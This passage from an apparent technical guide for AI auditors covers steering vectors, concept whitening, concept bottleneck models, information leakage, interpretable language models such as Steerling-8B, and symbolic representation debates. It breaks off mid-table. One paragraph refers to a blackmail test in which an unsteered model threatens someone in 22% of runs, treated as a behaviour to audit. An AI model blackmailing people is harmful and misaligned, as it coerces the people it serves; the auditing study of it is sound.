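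An auditor can use a prompt to test whether the model will follow an instruction, but the model can recognise the instruction as a request and refuse it. Steering changes an internal quantity without asking the model for anything, so the auditor can test the effect of that change.

### Concepts that only seem unsteerable

A steering test may fail because the steering vector was built poorly. In February 2026, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan showed in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* how much small choices in the method affect steering. They worked with 512 concepts, including fears, moods and expertise in academic fields. To build a vector, they ran prompts with and without a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" and compared the activations at one token near the end of the prompt.

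In Llama-3.1-8B, every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Although these tokens carry almost no meaning, the choice among them determined which concepts could be steered.

| Type of concept | Opening marker | Closing marker | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
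| Love of a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

Earlier work used the closing marker throughout. Anyone who tested fears that way would have concluded that the model has hardly any steerable representation of them.

The method in the last column uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token in a language model draws on earlier ones. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues took the token that attended most to the prefix, reasoning that it would hold most of the information about the concept. They also replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention, because a prefix about marriage affects some prompts far more than others. These changes raised the success rate above 90%. They then added a test to select the layers where attention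 to the prefix was unusually high, and the complete method steered about 95% of the concepts. The useful layers were in the middle of the small Llama, mostly early in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and late in the larger Qwen models.

A steering recipe can fail on a new model simply because it reuses the layers chosen for another model. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered three models towards joy at matching relative depths. The joy score rose by 0.55 and 0.42 in two of them, but by only 0.02 in the third.

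Some steering failures are predictable from the examples used to compute the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes the cosine between the activation difference in each matched pair and the average difference, which serves as the steering vector. If two pairs differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0) and both cosines are 0.89. If they differ by (2, 1) and (−2, 1), the average is (0, 1) and both cosines are 0.45, so the vector represents neither pair well. Low cosines predicted unreliable steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the two sets of examples are well separated. Both checks take little computation and can be run before any steering.

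### What a successful steering test shows

If steering a model along a direction produces the expected behaviour and suitable controls don't, the direction can cause that behaviour. Without steering, the model may still produce the behaviour through a different mechanism.

One reason is that pushes can be unnaturally large. The task vectors that worked in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models' activations. The study also changed which output label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. Similarly, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* found that vectors built from multiple-choice questions had a large average effect with the original answer labels and zero average effect when the labels were swapped. This would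 happen if the vectors pushed partly towards a behaviour and partly towards a particular label, and the two pushes cancelled out after the swap.

The direction is also not unique. Near a given activation, a small change δ alters the output by about Jδ, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each entry. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv,

so v and v + n have the same effect. Suppose the later layers use only the first of two entries. Pushing along (1, 0) and along (1, 5) then gives identical text, although the two vectors are 79 degrees apart. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that real models leave room for infinitely many such vectors, across several traits and extraction methods. Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish that v is the model's own representation of the concept.

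To find out whether the model normally uses the direction, an auditor has to start from unsteered runs. If the model does use it, the projection onto the direction should be higher in runs where the behaviour occurs, and removing that component should make the behaviour rarer. In the blackmail test, the auditor would check whether "desperate" readings rise before the unsteered model threatens anyone, then set those readings back to their usual level and see whether the blackmail rate falls below 22%.

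## Training networks with named concepts built in

Many different vectors can steer a network equally well, so a vector found after training may not be the network's own representation of the concept. Vectors found this way for different concepts can also overlap, as those for "red" and "triangle" did in networks Nicolson and colleagues trained. Designers can reduce both problems by choosing the concepts before training. They can reserve one coordinate of a layer for each concept, or make the network compute its answer from the concept values alone.

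### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, reserve coordinates for concepts by reshaping the layer. They point out that an ordinary layer can make unrelated concepts look alike in two ways. If all the activations lie far from zero, the vectors from zero to any two concepts point in roughly the same direction. This can also happen when the activations are centred on zero but form a long, thin cloud.

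Whitening removes both effects. With z as the activation, μ as the average activation and Σ as the covariance, it computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

After whitening, every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Suppose the covariance is [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], as in the praise example, and that pictures of beds centre on (2, 1) and pictures of people on (1, 2), measured from the overall average. The cosine between these centres is 0.8. Whitening moves them to (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24), which are at right angles.

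In this example each concept happens to land on its own coordinate. In general the layer has to be turned until they do, and any rotation of whitened activations is still whitened. The method therefore looks for a matrix Q, with columns q₁, q₂ and so on, that maximises

Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I.

The layer then passes on Qᵀψ(z), whose first coordinate responds to the first concept, and so on.

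Training alternates between two goals. Most steps adjust the network's weights to classify images better and leave Q alone. Every 20 batches, the procedure holds the weights fixed and turns Q slightly towards the concept examples:

Q_new = (I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ.

Here G is the gradient of the concept objective with its sign reversed, and η is the step size. The formula keeps the columns of Q at right angles for any G. The concept examples can come from a different dataset, so the main training images don't need concept labels.

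Chen and colleagues tested this on four networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using cropped pictures of everyday objects as the concepts. They replaced one normalisation layer in each trained network with a whitening layer, then trained the network for one more pass through the data. Accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop was in ResNet-18, from 54.5% to 53.9%, and two of the four networks improved slightly.

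Activations for different concepts also became much less similar, with their average cosine in ResNet-18 falling from about 0.74 to 0.05. An ordinary network with an extra penalty for misclassifying the concepts stayed at about 0.74, so training coordinates to detect concepts does not by itself separate them. To measure purity, Chen and colleagues used each coordinate as a concept detector and computed its AUROC. Across 14 objects, the whitened coordinates generally scored higher than CAVs from the original network.

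A coordinate may still not represent the concept it is named after. With whitening at the second layer, the images that scored highest for "airplane" mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background, because a layer that early cannot represent an aeroplane. With whitening at the sixteenth layer, the highest-scoring images showed aeroplanes. Whitening also forces apart related concepts, such as "airplane" and "sky". Chen and colleagues suggest giving such concepts a shared block of coordinates instead.

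A more serious problem is that uncorrelated coordinates can still carry information about each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, yet x determines x². In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a whitened network on handwritten digits with "is a 1" and "is a 2" as named coordinates. They could predict either concept, and also "is a 3", from any coordinate, even though the network met all the purity criteria from the original paper. This is partly because the purity score reduces each coordinate's map of the image to one number, while the next layer receives the whole map.

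### Concept bottlenecks

Whitening gives a concept a known place, but the network can ignore that coordinate and use the unnamed ones. A concept bottleneck closes this route. One part of the network, g, turns the input x into a score for each concept, and a second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The idea is old, but earlier versions lost to ordinary networks on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it by resizing one layer of a modern network so that it had one neuron per concept. They compared three ways to train it:

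- **Independent:** g learns to predict the labelled concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising (error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts).

As λ approaches zero, the joint version becomes an ordinary network. A very large λ makes it behave like the sequential one.

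One task was to grade arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
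| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3%, read with probes |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate, and the sequential version needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Linear probes on the ordinary network got almost three times as many attributes wrong as the bottleneck did (last column), which is one reason to build concepts in.

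Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. The labels therefore describe the typical member of a species rather than the bird in the photograph, which made the task easier than it looks.

A bottleneck can also make a network rely less on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck networks misclassified 48–50%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so no single background predicts it.

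### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that the network mistook a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur score, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, although it took several to make a large difference.

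The three training methods rank differently once someone corrects the concept scores. On the X-rays, the independent version was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best when all ten concepts were correct, because its second part had learned from true concept labels. A joint version with λ at 0.01 had learned scores that matched the concepts poorly, and replacing them with the true values made its grades slightly worse. Even high accuracy on both concepts and answers doesn't guarantee that corrections work. When a simple weighted sum replaced the small network in f, accuracy before corrections was similar but corrections helped less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

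The simulations assume that the expert is always right. They also test changes to the model's concept values, not to the patient. Swelling may predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate even though reducing the swelling would not cure the disease.

An auditor can use these corrections as a steering test with far less guesswork about the axis. Changing the bone-spur score and checking whether the grade changes shows whether the model uses that score, but it does not show that the score contains only information about bone spurs.

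### Leakage

Leakage means that a concept's score carries information about something other than the named concept. To demonstrate it in an extreme case, Mahinpei and colleagues trained the first part of a bottleneck to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second part then used only the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. Both concepts were false for every image, so its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

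The scores were probabilities, which reflect how closely an image resembles the concept. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so it might score 0.2 for "four" where the zero scores 0.01. Both scores mean "not a four", but the second part can use the difference to tell the digits apart. This leakage occurred even though the first part was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so training the two parts one after the other does not prevent it.

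When a concept is missing, joint training can push information about it into the scores for the other concepts. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. With true labels for only two of them, the best possible AUROC is 0.875, because the labels determine the answer when they agree, but either answer is equally likely when they differ. A jointly trained bottleneck with those two concepts reached 0.999 because their scores also carried information about the third number. Each score predicted the third number's sign with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably capture the missing concept.

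*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns the comparison between probabilities and plain yes-or-no values into a measure:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y in bits, c is the set of yes-or-no concept values, and ĉ is the set of probabilities. In the digit example, c is the same for every image, so H(y | c) is 1 bit. An accuracy of 69% implies that the probabilities carry at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

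*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage that don't require estimating information. The first retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the image or the answer, so a model that relies on what the concepts mean should do no better than chance (10% with ten classes). The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true values and compares accuracy. If accuracy falls, the model was using information in the scores other than the concepts themselves. The paper's model passed both tests, while a popular kind of bottleneck that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly.

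Information can also leak between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the condition

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ),

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. The score for concept i then reveals more about concept j than the true label for i does. Estimating these quantities is difficult in practice. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested an estimator mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier behind it.

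The simplest remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no values. This removes the fine differences between scores, but it usually lowers accuracy and doesn't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a good deal about the images. Other remedies are to train f on true labels, penalise shared information between the scores, and ask experts which concept is missing.

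Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as a defect. If a model has concepts for fur and stripes but none for scales, it cannot recognise reptiles reliably unless its concept scores carry extra information, and real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Even a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers from an incomplete list. He proposes allowing leakage but training the model to also answer well when someone has corrected all the concepts. His argument is a good one when a radiologist wants accurate grades and corrections that work. It is less reassuring in an audit for discrimination, because the extra information in a score for "stable employment" could be the applicant's sex. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem with neural networks in general.

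### Language models with concept layers

Researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of language models, according to *From Found to Designed* (2026). A strict bottleneck, which makes a model predict only from a fixed list of named concepts, suits knee X-rays better than open-ended text, because no list covers everything a writer might need. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add a second path for information the named concepts don't capture, and train it not to duplicate them.

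The largest model of this kind in the recent literature is Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it at Guide Labs on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words and can produce several at once. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the activation h into three parts:

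h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The second, u, is the same for a larger set of unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. Since the output step is a weighted sum, the score of any word y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k · w_y + u · w_y + ε · w_y,

where w_y is the output vector for that word. One can therefore read off exactly how much "state elections" added to the score of "ballot".

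No suitable list of concepts existed, so the team had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags and had the model name the groups. A classifier then labelled about 11 billion passages. These labels are rough. A judge model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, and they state only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. Training therefore compares each label with the chance that the concept appears at least once,

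1 − Π(1 − kₜ),

where kₜ is the concept's predicted probability at token t and the product runs over the masked tokens of the passage.

Several parts of the training are meant to limit leakage. Early on, the labelled concept values replace the model's own predictions, so that the output step learns what the labels mean. This replacement happens less often as training goes on. The training also penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Like whitening, this penalty removes only correlation, so other kinds of dependence can remain.

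Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance, because the models also differ in data and training. The team therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the performance loss does not grow with scale. That trend probably overstates how well the concept models improve with scale, because the concept layer held about 89% of all parameters at the smallest size, which hurt those models' performance and made later gains look faster. At 8 billion parameters, the layer's share is about 4%.

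The headline measure of transparency is the share of the three terms' total size that comes from concepts, both named and unnamed. It averages 87.6%. For example, if named concepts add 2 to a word's score, unnamed ones add 1.5 and the remainder adds 0.5, the measure is 3.5/4, or 87.5%, although named concepts supply only half of the total.

The generated names did fairly well. People who saw only the words typical of a concept rated these names at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people at 3.50, without knowing which was which. Names of neighbouring concepts scored 2.72 or less. This part of the study covered only 34 concepts and tested whether a name fits the text rather than the model's vector. To test the fit with the vector, a judge model compared each name with the words its vector promotes most, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that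 a vector named "sports" could also encode gender. The name would then be incomplete, even though the vector's contribution would still be calculated exactly.

To steer Steerling-8B, one adds the concept's own vector e, scaled to length 1, at every masked position and at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The strength is

γ = τ / (largest value of e · w_y over all words y),

so a single setting τ gives every concept the same maximum direct effect on a word's score. If the largest value is 0.5 and τ is 5, γ is 10. Nobody has to estimate the vector from examples, which removes one source of error in ordinary steering. However, the exact split of the word scores holds only at the concept layer. A push at earlier layers passes through the rest of the network, which may change its effect.

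When the team tried to suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting it from the word scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their vectors happened to point the opposite way. The final method avoids this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept promotes.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) uses no concept labels. It attaches small modules to several layers of an existing language model. Each module produces a short list of values, and the final answer depends only on those lists. The version for the language model Qwen has 12 lists of 64 values, or 768 in all. The values are directions discovered during training, and language models name them afterwards from the phrases that activate them. The models are small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card.

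| Task and base model | Score without concepts | Score with concepts | Drop in probability, top concepts removed | Drop, random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions, RoBERTa | 0.523 | 0.459 | 0.283 | 0.001 |
| Toxic comments, ModernBERT | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.347 | 0.003 |
| Missing verb, Qwen | 0.527 | 0.508 | 0.316 | 0.004 |

The first two tasks are scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the third by accuracy. The drop in the emotion score came mostly from rare emotions, and it shrank to about 0.014 when the team trained the base model on the task before freezing it.

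The last two columns show that the answers depend heavily on a few values, but they give little evidence about whether those values are meaningful. The test removes the values that contribute most to the answer, so a large drop is expected. On the emotion task, the largest gap between targeted and random removal came from a control model that had a single module and no training to make its values distinct.

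Ranjbar and colleagues also used the values to adjust a trained toxicity detector. They learned a multiplier for each value to make the score less sensitive to which group a comment mentions. Swapping the group then changed the toxicity logit by 0.236 on average, down from 0.448. F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the predicted probabilities became less well calibrated on one of two measures. Learning the multipliers didn't require concept names, so this adjustment would work even if every name were wrong.

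### The choice for an auditor

Auditors rarely design the system they examine, but they can advise a buyer or regulator on which design to ask for.

| Design | Labels needed before training | Performance lost | Where unnamed information can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, axes computed afterwards | None | None | Anywhere |
| Concept whitening | Examples of each concept, from any dataset | At most 0.6 points on scenes | Other coordinates, and the detail of each concept's map |
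| Concept bottleneck | Every concept on every training example | None on X-rays, 2–7 points on birds | The fine differences between scores |
| Steerling-8B | 33,732 concepts, labelled by a classifier | Within about 10% of models with more computation | Unnamed concepts and the remainder |
| Gated concept adapters | None | 0.01 to 0.06 on the tasks above | The values themselves, since the names come later |

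A strict bottleneck is most attractive where a profession already decides by an agreed list of signs, as radiologists do with arthritis. Labelling the concepts may add little work there, because a doctor is already looking at the image. In other fields, it takes a lot of expert work. Language models can reduce that work by writing the labels, but Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that such labels vary in reliability, and propose measuring the labels' uncertainty and using it in training. An auditor should at least ask who or what labelled the concepts and check a sample of the labels by hand.

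The developer also chooses the list of concepts, and can leave out the one that matters most to an auditor. A bank could build a credit scorer on income, debt and length of employment, and truthfully say that the model has no concept for gender. To test for leakage, the auditor can train one probe to predict gender from the model's concept scores and another to predict it from the true values of the same concepts. If the first probe does clearly better on held-out applicants, the scores carry information about gender beyond what the true values contain. The auditor can then replace the scores with the true values and see whether the gap between men's and women's credit ratings shrinks.

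## How concept axes compare with symbolic representations

A bank that wants readable credit decisions could go further than a concept bottleneck and replace the network with a written rule. Such a rule is a symbolic representation, in which discrete symbols are combined in explicit ways. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can do without symbols. An auditor can use their arguments to identify what a list of concept readings leaves out.

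### One loan decision in two forms

Suppose the bank's rule is

approve if STABLE and not INDEBTED and not MISSED.

STABLE means at least two years in the current job, INDEBTED means debt payments of at least 40% of income, and MISSED means a missed payment in the past year. Ana, an applicant, has been in her job for three years, pays 39% of her income towards debts and has missed no payments, so she gets the loan.

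A network might instead have concept axes for job stability, debt and missed payments, on which Ana's application has projections of 1.0, 1.2 and −0.5. If the later layers only took a weighted sum, her score might be

0.8 × 1.0 − 1.0 × 1.2 − 1.4 × (−0.5) = 0.3,

where any score above zero means approval.

The symbols are discrete, while the readings on the concept axes are graded. If Ana's debt payments rise to 41% of her income, she fails the rule. In the network, her debt reading might rise to 1.25 and her score fall to 0.25. The score shows that her case is close, but the rule gives her a reason she can check and dispute.

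The two forms also differ in whether one concept can offset another. In the weighted sum, a debt reading of 1.6 would give Ana a score of −0.1, but a stability reading of 2.0 would raise it to 0.7. Under the rule, no length of employment makes up for too much debt. Real networks are not limited to weighted sums and can learn something close to the rule, so an auditor has to test how the concepts combine.

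The rule has three yes-or-no conditions, so there are eight possible cases. Anyone can check all eight and prove that a missed payment always leads to rejection. But an auditor can only test the network on a sample of applicants. If the network rejects all 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with missed payments, the auditor can be 95% confident that it approves fewer than about 0.3% of such applicants, provided future applicants resemble the sample.

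The names in both concept axes and symbolic rules get their meaning from outside the system. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, point out that the labels people put on a network's parts play no role in how it runs. If someone renamed the "missed payments" axis "foreign-born", every decision would stay the same. In a symbolic machine, the structure of the symbols drives the computation, so changing "and" to "or" changes decisions, but renaming MISSED throughout the rule would not. The bank's definition and whoever fills in the field tie MISSED to real payments, much as labelled examples tie an axis to its concept.

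### The binding problem

Adding concept vectors loses the information about who did what to whom. Suppose a layer has two entries, with John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1) and loves = (1, 1). Then

John + loves + Mary = (1, 0) + (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2).

If a sentence is represented as the sum of its word vectors, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same representation, because the order of addition makes no difference. The problem of attaching each item to its role is called the binding problem.

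"Ana guarantees Ben's loan" and "Ben guarantees Ana's loan" contain the same three concepts but make different people liable. Language models can distinguish the two sentences because their activations also depend on word order, but a list of concept readings may not capture the difference. Similarly, a high reading for deception may not reveal whether the model is deceiving the user or the user is describing a fraud.

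One repair Fodor and Pylyshyn consider is to build the role into the feature, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This works for one clause but fails for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", which has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A feature such as "John as the agent of loving Mary" would separate them, but a system built this way needs roughly as many basic features as there are sentences.

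### Why Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds need symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is about human thought. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity. Someone who memorises a phrase book lacks it, since they can learn one phrase without learning any other. If sentences and thoughts consist of reusable parts in a structure, systematicity follows naturally, because the same parts and structure yield both sentences about John and the girl.

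Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference between symbolic systems and networks with two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the symbolic machine, the expression "A and B" literally contains A, and a single operation works on every expression of the form "P and Q". In their simple network, a node labelled "A and B" activates a node labelled "A". Inferring C from "C and D" requires separate nodes and another connection. They conclude that the mind is not a network at the level of its representations, but accept that a network could implement a symbolic system, as computer hardware implements a program.

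Today's language models handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John," so networks can behave systematically. That behavior doesn't show whether they use symbol-like parts to do it.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He gives each role a vector as well as each item, or filler. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of the filler f by every entry of the role r, and the whole structure is the sum

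Σ f ⊗ r

over all its filler–role pairs.

Let agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. "John loves Mary" becomes

John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, −1]] = [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

while "Mary loves John" becomes [[1, −1], [1, 1]]. The two sentences now differ.

One can also recover the agent in "John loves Mary" by multiplying each row by the agent vector entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by 2, the agent vector's squared length. The first row gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the second gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the agent is (1, 0), the vector for John. Smolensky's shorter account, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, explains that this kind of recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If there are too many roles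 for that, the fillers interfere with one another and accuracy declines gradually.

These products are large. The product of a filler with n entries and a role with m entries has n × m entries, so if each has 768, as many as one activation in the smallest GPT-2, a single pair takes 589,824 numbers. One layer of roles also doesn't solve the problem of Bill and Sally, because adding the products for "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" gives the same total as adding those for "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary". Separating them requires nested roles, such as "agent of the first clause", and a product of three 768-entry vectors has about 453 million entries.

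With tensor products, a concept axis can depend on which roles the concept fills in the examples used to build it. Suppose John is the agent in every example used to build his axis, so the axis points along John ⊗ agent, which is (1, 1, 0, 0) when written as one list. Its dot product with "John loves Mary" is 2, but with "Mary loves John" it is 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the axis doesn't detect John when he is the patient. If the examples have him in both roles equally often, the average is (1, 0, 0, 0), whose dot product with either sentence is 1. An auditor who wants an axis for deception in general should therefore collect examples with different deceivers, while one who cares only about deception by the model should use examples with other deceivers as the contrast set.

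### Whether the answer concedes the point

Smolensky thought that symbols can usefully describe the information in a network, even though the network processes that information by weighing many soft constraints at once. He did not want networks merely to imitate symbolic machines. He expected such imitations to be faster and to tolerate hardware faults better, but to be "just as brittle" as the originals.

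Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, respond to Smolensky's solution with a dilemma. If a network's processes are not sensitive to the parts of its representations, the theory fails to explain systematicity. If they are, the network is at best an implementation of a symbolic system. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintains that the solution still does not work.

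*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found tensor products, up to a linear transformation, in a wide range of trained models. The transformation can compress a product into fewer numbers, with some interference, which may explain how networks avoid needing the full number. The paper concludes that symbols are central to how these networks represent things, and so rejects the view that the networks' success makes symbols unnecessary. It also rejects the view that the networks simply implement symbol systems, because they do so only approximately.

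That approximation limits what an auditor can conclude from a rule extracted from a network. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) uses fillers and roles to extract such rules. Anything proved about the extracted rule holds for the network only where the two agree, so the auditor also has to measure how often they disagree, especially on unusual inputs.

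### Conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, proposes a level of representation between symbols and neural networks. He argues that neural networks largely lack a higher-level theory of representation, and offers a geometric one. A conceptual space has "quality dimensions", often derived from perception, such as hue and brightness. Objects are points in the space, similar objects lie close together, and concepts are regions. A symbol such as "red" gets its meaning from the region it names.

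In *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Williams say there is compelling evidence that natural properties correspond to convex regions, in which every point between two members is also a member. For example, in a space with monthly income and debt payments as its dimensions, the applicants whose payments are below a bank's limit of 40% of income form a convex region. If one applicant pays 600 out of 2,000 and another pays 1,400 out of 4,000, the point halfway between them, 1,000 out of 3,000, is also below the limit. "Unusual income" is not convex, because incomes of 200 and 8,000 may both be unusual while 4,100 is ordinary.

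*A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Hernández Conde) disputes the convexity requirement. The dispute matters for concept axes because an axis with a cut-off marks out everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is always a convex region. An auditor who uses one therefore assumes convexity without testing it. The assumption fails for "striped" in the earlier example of tigers, zebras, lions and cows.

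A network's activation space also lacks dimensions with predefined meanings and distances that reflect similarity, both of which Gärdenfors takes as given. Training does not fix the angles and distances between a network's concepts, so two loan applications with nearby activations need not be alike in any way that a loan officer would recognise.

### Networks that detect and rules that decide

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, distinguish two reasons for wanting symbols in AI: a system might need them for its own reasoning, and people need them to communicate with the system. They regard the first as an open question but find the second compelling either way, so they argue that AI systems should maintain a symbolic interface.

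Hybrid systems, usually called neuro-symbolic, detect concepts with a network and reason over them with rules. The simplest kind adds rules to an existing network. For example, a method by Ribeiro and Leite, described in Lee and colleagues' survey of concept explanations, trains probes for "long train" and "freight train" and passes the results to a rule that concludes "long freight train". The conclusion follows logically from the probes' readings, but the network may not use either concept in its own decision.

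The Deep Concept Reasoner, described in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), makes each decision by evaluating a logical rule that it writes itself. It represents each concept as both a truth value between 0 and 1 and a longer list of numbers called an embedding. It uses the embeddings only to write the rule, then evaluates the rule on the truth values. Suppose it writes "STABLE and not INDEBTED" for an applicant whose truth values are 0.9 for STABLE and 0.2 for INDEBTED. "Not INDEBTED" is then 0.8. The result is 0.8 if "and" means the smaller of the two values, and 0.72 if it means their product. With a cut-off of 0.75, the applicant is approved under the first definition and rejected under the second, so an auditor needs to know how the rule is calculated as well as how it is worded.

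The larger risk is in how the system chooses the rule. Two applicants with identical truth values can have different embeddings, so they may face different rules. If the embeddings encode gender, the system could apply a stricter rule to women even if each rule looks fair on its own. An auditor can check for this by comparing the rules the system produces for men and women whose truth values match.

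*CLMN* (2025) applies similar ideas to language models. For each concept and each possible answer, one small network estimates whether the concept counts for or against the answer and another estimates how relevant it is. According to the paper, the resulting rules are likely to classify poorly on their own because they don't use all the information in the model's feature vectors. A hybrid can combine the rules with those vectors to make up for the missing information, but its rules explain less of its answers as it relies more on the vectors.

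### Reasoning shortcuts

A neuro-symbolic hybrid can follow its rules and give the right answers even when its concepts have the wrong meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analyse this failure, called a reasoning shortcut, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. It usually arises because developers train the system on final answers but not on the concepts themselves.

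Suppose a bank trains a network to read application files and report two concepts, INDEBTED and MISSED. A fixed rule then rejects anyone with either. The training data contain only the correct decisions, and the network learns the following:

| Applicant's true situation | Concepts the network reports | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | Neither | Approve | Yes |
| Indebted only | MISSED | Reject | Yes |
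| Missed payment only | MISSED | Reject | Yes |
| Both problems | MISSED | Reject | Yes |

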